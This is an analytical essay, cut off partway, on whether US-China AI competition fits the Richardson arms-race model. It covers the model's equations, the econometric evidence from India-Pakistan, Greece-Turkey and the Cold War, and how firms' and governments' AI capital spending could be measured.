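# Testing whether great-power AI competition behaves like an arms race

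## What the claim of an AI arms race says

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and officials, executives and journalists often describe their competition as an arms race. This description implies that each country builds AI because the other does. Scholars have tried to test similar claims about navies, missiles and defense budgets since the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put the idea into equations after the First World War, and much of their method carries over to AI. Testing the claim first requires specifying what evidence would count against it, which people who call the competition an arms race seldom do.

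### Who asserts a race and who denies it

Talk of an AI race is easy to find in Washington. All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, endorsed its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The Trump administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* opens by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a September 2026 statement by Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements all describe a race, but some politicians say "arms race" outright, including a House Republican whom *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes from a hearing.

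The urgency comes from an expectation that AI will match and then far exceed human abilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. (The commission used a stricter definition of AGI, systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.) A government might want to get there first to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A superintelligent system might, for instance, cripple an adversary's military command networks or improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who found that Silicon Valley's views on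 AI made more sense to him once he had learned Bostrom's term.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of such a lead could set off a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds. Both can end up less secure than when they started, even if neither wants a fight.

People have disputed the claim since at least 2019, when Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate, said that the United States was losing the AI arms race to China. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied that machine learning is a set of methods with uses ranging from recognizing images to composing music, and asked what anyone was racing toward. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not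 an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that an arms race in military AI could develop within it. The defense analyst Paul Scharre adds that military AI budgets are growing too slowly to count as an arms race.

Chinese officials object to the language too. Asked about the AI race in June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Her colleague Guo Jiakun spoke against "vicious competition" that September, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Both were saying how countries should behave, and neither denied that a race exists.

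### What makes something an arms race

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) defines arms races as enduring rivalries between two hostile powers that prompt "competitive acquisition of military capability". Under this definition, the rivalry must cause the acquisition. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so when either of those navies grew, Britain needed more ships.

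An ordinary race, unlike an arms race, has a finish line and a prize for whoever gets there first. The contest to put people on the Moon was a race in this sense. So was the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, because, as Roggeveen points out, the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one before the Americans did.

Commercial competition is different too, because firms watch their customers and each other, and a domestic competitor may worry them far more than a foreign one. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank, describes the making of AI tools as largely a business contest among dozens of private actors, with revenue and market share as the best measures of success. Two countries can also be rivals for decades, over trade, Taiwan or status, without either one building anything in response to the other. The United States and China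 clearly have both commercial competition and a general rivalry, but neither is evidence that one side's effort drives the other's.

Lewis objects mainly to the word "arms". He argues that AI is software, which is hard to make lethal and hard to count, whereas the battleships and missiles of earlier arms races could be tallied. On a strict reading of Smith's definition, he has a point about most of the industry, since a data center that runs office chatbots is not military capability. But his objection leaves open why the two countries are acquiring AI, and a build-up of general-purpose computers could track a rival's build-up as closely as any fleet did. It is therefore worth testing the slightly weaker claim that AI effort behaves the way arms do in an arms race, whether or not AI counts as arms.

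AI effort here means any measurable input a side puts into AI. It could be measured by capital spending (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips), by compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), or by public budgets, research or policy. The choice matters because the two countries have different strengths, so the rivalry might look lopsided when measured by chips but close when measured by robots. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 percent and the Chinese share at around 10 percent, but expects Chinese firms to gain ground in spreading cheaper models abroad and in building AI into machines and factories.

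### The finish-line argument

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors, makes the fullest case that the race is an illusion. It argues that AI has no equivalent of the space race's flag on the Moon, because capabilities keep accumulating and any lead is temporary. A country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should say so in public.

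Another part of the arms race claim is that AI knowledge leaks, so when the leader speeds up, followers tend to speed up too. Some knowledge leaks through publication. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake them. Some leaks through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The American company Anthropic has described distillation campaigns by three Chinese labs, involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sometimes a demonstration is enough. OpenAI disclosed little about its method when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1.

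Arbel and Tokson concede some exceptions. A few producers have held their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, because those leads depend on factories and skills that nobody can learn from a paper. They also consider AI that improves itself, where a small lead might compound into a large one. They answer that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress.

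This seems the weakest part of the professors' case. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up AI research are arguably already visible in the role coding agents now play in AI engineering. To frighten a rival, a lead only has to last long enough for someone to use it. Wang, who shares the professors' doubts, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American superintelligence unless its advantage is immediately decisive, so his argument leaves the same gap.

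Even if Arbel and Tokson are right on every point, the claim of an arms race still stands. Smith cites the historian Joseph Maiolo, who observes that arms races lack the clear start and finish lines of athletic races. The Americans and Soviets spent forty years in what could fairly be called an open-ended accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Leaks don't rule out an arms race either. The United States lost its monopoly on the bomb in 1949, and most of the build-up came afterwards, when the two sides could react to each other.

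The argument weakens the promise of victory, and with it much of the reason to race. It also makes the race harder to measure. If a follower can copy cheaply, an American breakthrough might raise Chinese capability while reducing the spending China needs to reach it. China would then appear to be chasing hard if judged by its capabilities, but easing off if judged by its spending.

### Five explanations for the same build-up

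If American and Chinese spending on data centers both doubled in a year, the cause could be an arms race, in which each country's spending drives the other's. It could also be domestic pressures in each country that are unrelated to the other, or a third country that both are responding to. Smith calls this the identification problem: different causes can produce the same data, so they cannot be distinguished from the data alone. Five hypotheses cover most of the arguments about the United States and China.

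In the strict sense, an arms race is what scholars call an action-reaction process, in which each side's effort rises because the other side's effort rose. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national competition, ties the danger of an AI arms race to adversaries' relative AI power becoming a focus of decision-making. Without that focus, two countries may only be modernizing side by side. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes such "parallel modernization" from reciprocal competition.

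In a one-sided reaction, one country responds to the other, but the other does not respond in turn. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh remarks that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that he finds the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West. Rendall and colleagues likewise see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. That would make the United States the only one reacting. But China could instead be the one reacting. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes an article on the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet which argued that American sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate on their own. If so, Chinese effort responds to American policy, whatever Chinese officials think about racing.

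Another possibility is that each country's build-up has its own domestic causes. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas, looking back at the Cold War, judged the action-reaction account of weapons programs "at least highly dubious" and attributed the build-up to each country's own armaments policy. AI competition could be explained in a similar way. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are racing along other dimensions because of constraints on their industry and the priorities of their government. But some of those constraints come from abroad. American export controls, which limit the sale of listed technology to other countries, affect which chips Chinese firms can buy, so a constraint that looks domestic may be partly the result of American policy.

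A common cause would affect both countries at once. The obvious candidate is technical progress, which makes AI more valuable to everybody. In 1990, the peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch listed "technological imperatives" among the causes of arms acquisition. The case of o1 and R1 shows how hard it is to distinguish the effects of technical progress from one country's reaction to the other. DeepSeek may have built R1 in response to an American rival. Or researchers everywhere may have long suspected that the approach would work, as Arbel and Tokson say they had, and one public success made it the obvious next thing to build. If American firms merely act on new techniques sooner than Chinese firms do, Chinese spending will lag behind American spending, and the lag will look like a reaction in statistical tests that rely on timing.

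Last, talk of a race may start one. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Liu and Widder describe a version of this cycle involving one chip. American controls led Nvidia to make the H800, a scaled-down processor that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and American officials took the result as grounds for more controls. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Once talk has started a race, the data look the same as they would under mutual reaction, so only records from before spending rose sharply can show whether the talk or the race came first.

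The hypotheses predict different things about timing, about countries outside the rivalry, and about what would happen if one side eased off.

| Hypothesis | Timing of changes in AI effort | Countries outside the rivalry | If one side cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual reaction | A rise on either side comes before an extra rise on the other | No matching rise | The other side slows as well |
| One-sided reaction | Rises in country A come before rises in country B, and never the reverse | No matching rise | B slows if A cuts; A ignores a cut by B |
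| Separate domestic drives | Each side follows its own profits, credit, budgets and plans | Each follows its own conditions | No change |
| Common cause | Both sides rise after technical advances, whichever country made them | They rise too | No change |
| Race started by talk | Race talk grows first, ahead of any rise in the rival's measured effort; mutual reaction follows | A rise only where leaders take up the race talk | Depends on whether the other side's leaders believe the cut |

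More than one row can hold at the same time. American companies might build data centers for profit while American officials write chip rules with China in mind. Capital spending would then fit domestic drives, and export controls would fit reaction. The last column bears most directly on whether the two governments could slow down together, but it has the fewest observations. The closest thing to a cut so far may be Washington's repeated loosening of its chip controls, which included allowing Nvidia's H200 to be shipped to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues read this loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

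## The Richardson model and its record on past arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began putting the causes of war into equations while he served in the Friends' Ambulance Unit during the First World War. He drew on the common idea that if one side has armaments, the others must have them too, as Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, wrote afterwards. Richardson's model has one equation for each of two countries, and most statistical tests for an action-reaction process still start from this pair.

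### The two equations

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variable x is country A's level of arms, and y is country B's. The expression dx/dt is the rate at which x changes over time, t. If t is in years and dx/dt equals 5, A is adding arms at a rate of 5 units a year.

The reaction coefficient, k, measures how strongly A responds to B's arms. When k is 0.2, every 100 units that B holds lead A to add 20 units a year. The fatigue coefficient, a, measures how much A's own arms slow its buildup. When a is 0.3, every 100 units that A holds reduce its growth by 30 units a year. The grievance term, g, covers whatever does not depend on either side's current arms, such as old hostility or ambition, and it can be negative between friendly countries. In the equation for B, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

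Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but planners who do calculate can behave in much the same way. In 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations from an imagined missile war. Each side wants enough missiles left after a first strike to retaliate, so it needs more when the other side has more. The build-up levels off if an attacker must use more than one missile to destroy one.

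### When a build-up settles and when it runs away

Both countries stop building when both rates of change are zero, which means that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Substituting one line into the other gives the levels at which they would rest:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If all the terms are positive, these levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. The same condition determines whether the two sides return to these levels after a disturbance. Suppose that B adds one unit and keeps it. A's resting level rises by k/a units, and B's resting level rises by l/b units for each unit A adds, so B's original unit leads it to add another kl/ab units. If kl/ab is less than one, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If it is more than one, each round is larger and the levels grow without limit.

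Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, reach this condition formally. The rates at which disturbances grow or shrink are the two values of

½ [−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

and both values are negative exactly when ab exceeds kl. With positive coefficients, the quantity under the root is never negative, so the two-country model cannot produce cycles.

The table shows what happens when both fatigue coefficients are 0.3 and the other terms vary. The units are arbitrary.

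| Case | k | l | g and h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 0 | 0 | 10 | Both sides settle at about 33 |
| Mutual reaction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | Both sides settle at 100 |
| Strong mutual reaction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | No stable level; equal rivals come to grow about 10 percent a year |
| Mutual reaction, doubled grievance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | Both sides settle at 200 |
| One-sided reaction | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | A settles at about 33, B at about 56 |

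Mutual reaction triples the level that each side would hold on its own, from 33 to 100, and then growth stops. So two countries with flat arms budgets may still be reacting to each other strongly. (Stability here only means that the numbers settle. The two countries can be heavily armed and close to war.)

With reaction coefficients of 0.4, kl is 0.16, which is more than 0.09, the product of the fatigue coefficients. The formula then gives a resting level of minus 100, which is impossible for any country. For equal rivals the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x + 10. Two countries that start at 100 each grow at 20 percent a year at first, and the rate falls toward 10 percent as the fixed 10 units become small relative to x.

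Doubling the grievances also produces what looks like a race. Both sides climb from 100 toward 200, growing about 5 percent a year over the first decade, although neither has become more responsive to the other. Mutual reaction magnifies the change, since without it the same shift in grievances would move each side only from 33 to 67. But the larger grievances started the climb, and a researcher who saw only the two rising lines might well conclude that the two sides had begun reacting more strongly to each other.

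The number of rivals also affects whether an arms race stabilizes. Suppose a third country with the same coefficients joins the pair that settled at 100. Each country now reacts to two others, so its total reaction to equally armed rivals is 0.4, which exceeds its fatigue of 0.3. All three then build up arms without limit, even though any two of them alone would settle. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that researchers cannot study two countries in isolation from the wider strategic setting. They also expect reaction coefficients to change over time, which is a problem because the method has to treat them as fixed for long enough to estimate them.

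Countries might also respond to how fast a rival is growing rather than to how much it has. Beckmann and colleagues found that in this version, fatigue no longer determines the outcome. The race is stable if each side answers an increase with a smaller one, and one country's restraint can offset a rival's aggression.

### From equations to a regression

Richardson's equations describe continuous change, but governments publish budgets once a year. To estimate the coefficients, researchers rewrite each equation in yearly steps:

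x(t) − x(t−1) = g + k·y(t−1) − a·x(t−1) + c·w(t) + e(t)

The left side is the change in A's arms from last year to this year. On the right, y(t−1) and x(t−1) are last year's levels. The term w(t) controls for budget, usually with national income, because richer countries can buy more of everything, and c measures its effect. The error term e(t) collects all other influences, such as coups and bad harvests. A regression finds the values of g, k, a and c that best fit the recorded changes, and a second regression does the same for B. The data are consistent with mutual reaction if k and l are both clearly above zero, and with a one-sided reaction by B if only l is.

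Every part of testing the model involves a choice that Richardson left open. A one-year lag makes sense if planners see a rival's last budget before they write their own, but weapons programs can take a decade. Researchers also have to choose whether to measure each country's arms by its military budget, military share of national income or warhead count. Smith notes that even the exchange rate used to compare two budgets can change the estimates. Budgets also measure spending rather than the military strength it produces, so a country that spends wastefully can look stronger than it is.

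Trends are another problem, because two series that rise for unrelated reasons can fit each other very well in a regression. The usual remedy is to test for cointegration, which means checking whether the two series keep returning to a fixed relation with each other or merely rise at the same time.

Yearly data are also scarce. Even with a single control in each equation, the pair has eight regression coefficients and three numbers describing the errors, all of which must be estimated from thirty-odd years of budgets. Longer lags and more controls quickly increase that number.

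When a regression shows no reaction, it is hard to tell whether the countries are not reacting to each other or the researcher picked the wrong lag, measure or control. Smith points out that the reverse problem is just as real, because someone who tries enough combinations of lags, measures and controls will probably find one that confirms what they already believed.

### What fatigue means

Even a precise estimate of the fatigue coefficient is hard to interpret. Smith gives three readings of it, all with identical equations.

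Richardson himself interpreted the coefficient as a measure of exhaustion. Arms cost money, and the more a country has, the harder it is to pay for additional ones. On this interpretation, a coefficient of 0.3 means a country is under strain, and cheap credit or a booming economy should lower the coefficient.

Alternatively, the coefficient could be the speed at which a country closes the gap between the arms it has and the arms it wants. Rearranging the equation for A gives dx/dt = a × (desired level − x), where the desired level is (k/a)y + g/a. In the example that settled at 100, each side wants two-thirds of whatever its rival has, plus 33. On this reading, a coefficient higher than 0.3 would mean that the country reaches its target sooner.

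The coefficient could instead reflect bureaucratic inertia, the resistance of established budgets and organizations to change. Then it might stay the same through a boom and shift only when someone reorganizes the ministry. Predicting whether a build-up will run out of money requires knowing which of these readings is right, and the regression does not show which one is.

### The identification problem in numbers

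The example also shows how different causes can produce the same data. The two countries that react to each other with coefficients of 0.2 settle at 100. Two countries that ignore each other, with reaction coefficients of zero, grievances of 10 and fatigue of only 0.1, also settle at 100. If both pairs start from zero, all four countries reach 63 after ten years and 86 after twenty.

The paths match exactly because x and y are equal in both pairs. When y equals x, 0.2y − 0.3x equals −0.1x, so no amount of data from such a pair could distinguish strong fatigue offset by reaction from weak fatigue with no reaction.

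The runaway case also has two possible explanations. Growth of 0.1x + 10 a year could come from two rivals provoking each other, or from an arms industry in each country whose lobbying power grows with its budget. Smith makes this point about exponential growth in general.

Expectations can even reverse which side appears to be reacting. If A's planners foresee that B will build up next year and start their own buildup early, A's rise comes first, and the regression will show B reacting to A.

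Researchers can separate the explanations by studying a period in which the two sides diverge, ideally because something affected only one of them. If A's arms jump for reasons unrelated to B, and B's arms then rise more than they otherwise would have, it is much more plausible that B is reacting to A. Most pairs of rivals have few such episodes.

### The record on accepted arms races

Richardson tested his model on the case that had inspired it. He added up the military spending of each of the two alliances that fought the First World War, for 1908 to 1914, and found that it had grown exponentially, as the model predicts when kl exceeds ab. He took this as support. But he had only seven yearly figures for each alliance, and domestic causes can also produce exponential growth. Adding up allies also hides each government's spending, since the total can rise smoothly while one ally's spending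 surges and another's stalls.

Later researchers had longer data series and better statistics, but their results were mostly disappointing. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, describe attempts to estimate Richardson's model as generally unsuccessful. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, name India and Pakistan as one of the few pairs for which the evidence has been consistent.

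Dunne and Smith found a fairly stable relation of Richardson's type between India's and Pakistan's military spending, in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. In the 1990s version of this work, India's spending tended to return to about twice Pakistan's. After the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute revised its figures, the same method for nearly the same years gave a ratio of about two and a half. The relation broke down after 1997, around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons, as India's spending moved steadily further above Pakistan's.

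India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, so the breakdown need not mean that their rivalry had cooled. A Carnegie Endowment (2012) analysis of their missile programs offers a more plausible explanation. Pakistan was building systems to deter Indian conventional attacks, while India was mainly strengthening its deterrent against China. "Both states may be racing," it concluded, but on different tracks and toward different goals. In that case, total spending is a poor guide to what either side is reacting to, and the model needs to include China.

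Studies with other designs weaken the evidence for Richardson's model even in the years when it seemed to fit. Saadet Deger and Somnath Sen, who studied 1960 to 1985, found that 100 extra dollars of Indian spending was followed by about 8 extra dollars of Pakistani spending the next year, while India showed no detectable response to Pakistan. They judged the race to be perhaps more political rhetoric than fact. Ido Oren studied 1947 to 1990 and included a measure of how belligerently each country behaved. He found that both armed in response to the other's belligerence. Once he accounted for that, each tended to spend less when the other spent more, the opposite of what Richardson's model predicts. Jülide Yildirim and Nadir Öcal, using data for 1949 to 2003 and controlling for income and population, again found that each country's spending helped to predict the other's. Studies have therefore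 found the best-documented arms race in this literature to be mutual, one-sided or absent, depending on the years and the controls.

Richardson's model fits Greece and Turkey less well, even though they have been hostile neighbors for decades and nearly went to war more than once. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith found some long-run connection between the two countries' military budgets, but not one that fits the model. In *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000) used a statistical model to sort each country's years from 1958 to 1997 into high and low shares of national income spent on the military, and then estimated how likely each country was to switch. If the two were playing tit for tat, each would copy what the other had done the year before. The data were inconsistent with this for both countries, and fitted the simpler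 idea that each moved between high and low spending on its own. Both tended to stay at high or low spending for a long time, which suggests political and bureaucratic inertia.

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith call the statistical evidence for a Cold War arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union ambiguous and very dependent on how researchers set up the model, even though that rivalry is most people's idea of an arms race. Several studies from the 1980s onward found that domestic conditions explained each superpower's spending better than the other's spending did. Poor data was surely part of the problem. Nobody believed the budgets Moscow published, so researchers relied on American intelligence estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense, but American planners before then could only have reacted to the lower number.

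Pooling many countries gets around the shortage of yearly data but assumes that they all react alike. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith did this for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, controlling for income, population, war and democracy. They found that spending by a country's rivals had a small effect on its own spending, which they could not distinguish from zero. When they left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, spending by the wider group of countries that affect a country's security, mostly its neighbors, had a clear positive effect. These results would be odd if enemies drive each other's budgets, but they would make sense if countries copy their neighbors or if whole regions become more or less dangerous at once. The sample is also mostly from after the Cold War and includes few wars between states.

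Beckmann and colleagues asked whether the equations describe conflict at all. They used a database of news events about Ethiopia and Eritrea, covering their war of 1998 to 2000 and about three years on either side. Each event had a score from −10 to 10 for how hostile or cooperative it was, and they used the running total to measure hostility. Each side's hostile acts helped predict the other's, as the model's reaction term implies. But a country's own accumulated hostility did not help predict its later behavior, which it should have done if fatigue were holding the country back. They concluded that the equations are of limited use for describing how a conflict escalates.

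This is weaker evidence against arms-race research than it sounds. The test used news events rather than weapons, and it covered a shooting war, in which fighting comes in campaigns and pauses for the rains. Beckmann and colleagues accept that their criticism need not apply to arms races, which Richardson designed the equations to describe. If anything, the part of the model that matters most here, each side's reaction to the other, held up in the test.

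### Counting arms races by growth rates

Researchers comparing hundreds of rivalries cannot estimate a separate model for each, so they use a threshold instead. In 1983, the political scientist Paul Diehl counted a mutual build-up when both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the three years before a dispute. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison looked only at pairs of countries that historians regard as rivals, and required growth of at least 8 percent in spending or troops in each of three consecutive years.

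Such thresholds are transparent and easy to apply, but they detect any two series that rise together, whatever the cause. Two countries in separate booms would pass even if neither reacted to the other. Looking only at known rivals, as Gibler and his colleagues did, excludes some of these cases, though rivals can also have separate booms at the same time. The threshold also misses real reactions. If the pair in the example that settles at 100 starts from zero, it passes for the first eight years and fails in every later year, although its reaction coefficients never change.

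Richardson cared less about the speed of growth than about whether it was accelerating. He considered a race dangerous when each yearly increase was larger than the last. This test distinguishes the settling pair in the example from the runaway pair, since the increases shrink in the first and grow in the second. It does not show whether growth comes from rivals reacting to each other or from an industry that feeds its own growth.

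Most of these datasets were built for a different debate, over whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers. Of the 28 that he coded as having an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected to his index and to his splitting of the two world wars into many pairs of countries, which meant that those two wars supplied most of his cases of war. When Diehl recoded the data, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. Richardson had already noticed that historians mention an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

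Gibler and his colleagues looked for races in peaceful years as well as before disputes, and found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is better evidence than Wallace's, but rivals who expect a war will arm for it, and in that case the race is a symptom of their conflict. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urged researchers to work out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and scholars still disagree. Two countries can be in an arms race whether or not it makes war more likely, so researchers can test whether a race exists without settling this debate.

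### When bigger is better

Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator raised a more basic objection in 1999. Richardson's equations are linear, so the hundredth unit of a rival's arms provokes the same response as the first. Brito and Intriligator argued that this implicitly assumes constant or declining returns to scale, meaning that doubling the effort at most doubles the result. They thought the Richardson approach should be abandoned if a new military technology has increasing returns.

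A small change to the example gives the two countries two possible resting levels. Suppose that a technology is nearly useless below some scale and powerful above it, so each side ignores its rival until the rival holds 60 units, and then adds a flat 20 units a year in response. Fatigue is still 0.3 and grievance is still 10. If both sides start low, they settle at 33 units and never alarm each other. If both start high, they settle at 100. Their fears and costs are the same in both cases, so the level they settle at depends on where they started.

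A regression on data from the low level would find no reaction and would badly mispredict what would happen if one side crossed 60. An agreement that took both sides from 100 to 50 would hold by itself, because neither would have a reason to climb back, but one that stopped at 70 would not.

In Smith's account of Brito and Intriligator, increasing returns also favor whoever is already ahead. The weaker side may then stop trying to match the leader and invest in something else, as insurgents do when they turn to terrorism instead of building tanks. The weaker side is still reacting, perhaps strongly, but a researcher who compares only the two sides' tanks will see one side building and the other doing nothing.

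AI may plausibly have increasing returns, at least if AI systems come to speed up AI research, and China's emphasis on cheap models and robots could be this kind of sideways response. This is only a possibility so far, but it is a good reason not to base the whole test on the same single measure for both countries.

### How much a failure to find a race can mean

Researchers have found a fairly consistent reaction in only one of the three rivalries that people most readily call arms races, and even that result depends on the study design. The method may be weak and miss reactions that really happened. Or it may work, and Senghaas may have been right that much of what looked like mutual escalation in the Cold War was each country following its own plans. The second explanation deserves more credit than it usually gets, because the main reason for believing in these races was that both sides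 were hostile and arming, which could also happen if each were arming for its own domestic reasons. But the estimates change so much with the choice of years, data and controls that the method's weakness must be a large part of the explanation.

Suppose that a regression detects a real arms race one time in three and gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no race. Someone who initially thought a race was as likely as not should still put the chance of one at about 41 percent after a negative result. A positive result would raise it to about 87 percent. If the researcher tried several specifications and the false positive rate rose to one in five, the same positive result would raise it to only about 62 percent.

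These rates are invented, but researchers can estimate the real ones before they look at any result. They can generate artificial series as short and noisy as the real ones, with a known reaction coefficient, and count how often the regression detects the reaction. If it does so nine times in ten, with a false alarm rate of one in twenty, then failing to find a reaction in the real data would lower the probability of a race from 50 percent to about 10 percent. If it detects the reaction only one time in three, the same failure would be weak evidence against a race.

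## Choosing the actors and measuring their AI effort

Richardson's equations need two sides, each able to see what the other has and decide what to add. With navies, the sides were clearly governments, which ordered the ships and paid for them. In AI, governments write the rules, but companies make most of the purchases. Before collecting data, a researcher has to decide whether x and y stand for the AI effort of governments, companies or whole countries.

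### Who is racing

The American effort looks tiny if we treat governments as the racers and measure effort by public spending. Between 2013 and 2024, the United States put about $20.4 billion of public money into AI contracts and grants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the four companies spend as much in about nine days as the government put into AI over those twelve years. If the American government is racing, it is mainly using export controls, permits and pressure on allies, nearly all of which a budget series would miss.

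The Chinese state is hard to treat as a single actor. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts American capital markets with Chinese state-led financing, and places 80 percent of the competition for government support in China at the local level. That figure covers industrial policy in general, so the share for AI could differ. A city that subsidizes a data center may be competing with other Chinese cities rather than with the United States.

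Firms are the natural choice if the actors are whoever decides to spend. There are also more firms than great powers, which gives the regression more data. A researcher could regress Alibaba's spending on both Tencent's and Amazon's to see which of the two Alibaba seems to follow. But if Microsoft builds data centers because Google does, that isn't an arms race with China.

Adding the firms up into national totals, the comparison most people quote, hides who is reacting to whom. If Meta builds because Google did, and Tencent builds because Alibaba did, both totals rise, and a regression on them could easily credit the rise to the foreign rival. Richardson's totals for the alliances of 1914 had the same flaw. The totals are also less national than they look, because firms can raise money through the rival country's banks, which is hard to imagine for a navy. When ByteDance, the Chinese company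 that created TikTok, lined up a $29.6 billion loan in September 2026, the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase coordinated it (丁, 2026, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*).

It seems best to treat governments and firms as separate actors, each with its own measure of AI effort. Researchers can then compare firms' spending with that of rivals at home and abroad, and governments' rules with what those governments could see the other country doing. The two tests may well give different results.

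### Capital spending

*US vs. China*, by the American investment manager Capital Group, offers a useful starting comparison. It puts capital spending by large American technology firms at $425 billion in 2025 and a projected $791 billion in 2026, compared with $57 billion and $118 billion for Chinese firms. The estimates are as of July 31, 2026, use Bloomberg and FactSet data, and exclude government spending.

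The American figures are reliable. The big firms are publicly listed and report their purchases to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. The research group Epoch AI takes its quarterly series for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle directly from those filings. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for 2025, within about 2 percent of Capital Group's number. Its annual series starts in 2020, when the total was $97 billion.

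For 2026, the companies' own guidance from October is better than an estimate from July. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion that year, and had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. He leaves out Oracle, which may explain much of the gap between his total and Capital Group's.

The Chinese figures are much less reliable, mainly because ByteDance is a private company and does not publish its accounts. *China's Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (Malik, 2025) cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in 2026. The plan had grown by May, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). By September, Bloomberg's sources put the figure at up to $70 billion. The estimate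 for ByteDance had tripled in nine months, while guidance for the four American firms had risen by about 14 percent since January. If Capital Group used the $70 billion figure, about three-fifths of its Chinese total for 2026 comes from a leaked plan.

Alibaba and Tencent do report capital spending every quarter, which allows a check. The table gives their spending in billions of dollars, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

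| Quarter of 2026 | Alibaba | Tencent | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.0 | 4.8 | about 133 |
| April to June | 10.1 | 7.9 | about 172 |
| July to September | 7.5 | 12.1 | over 210 |

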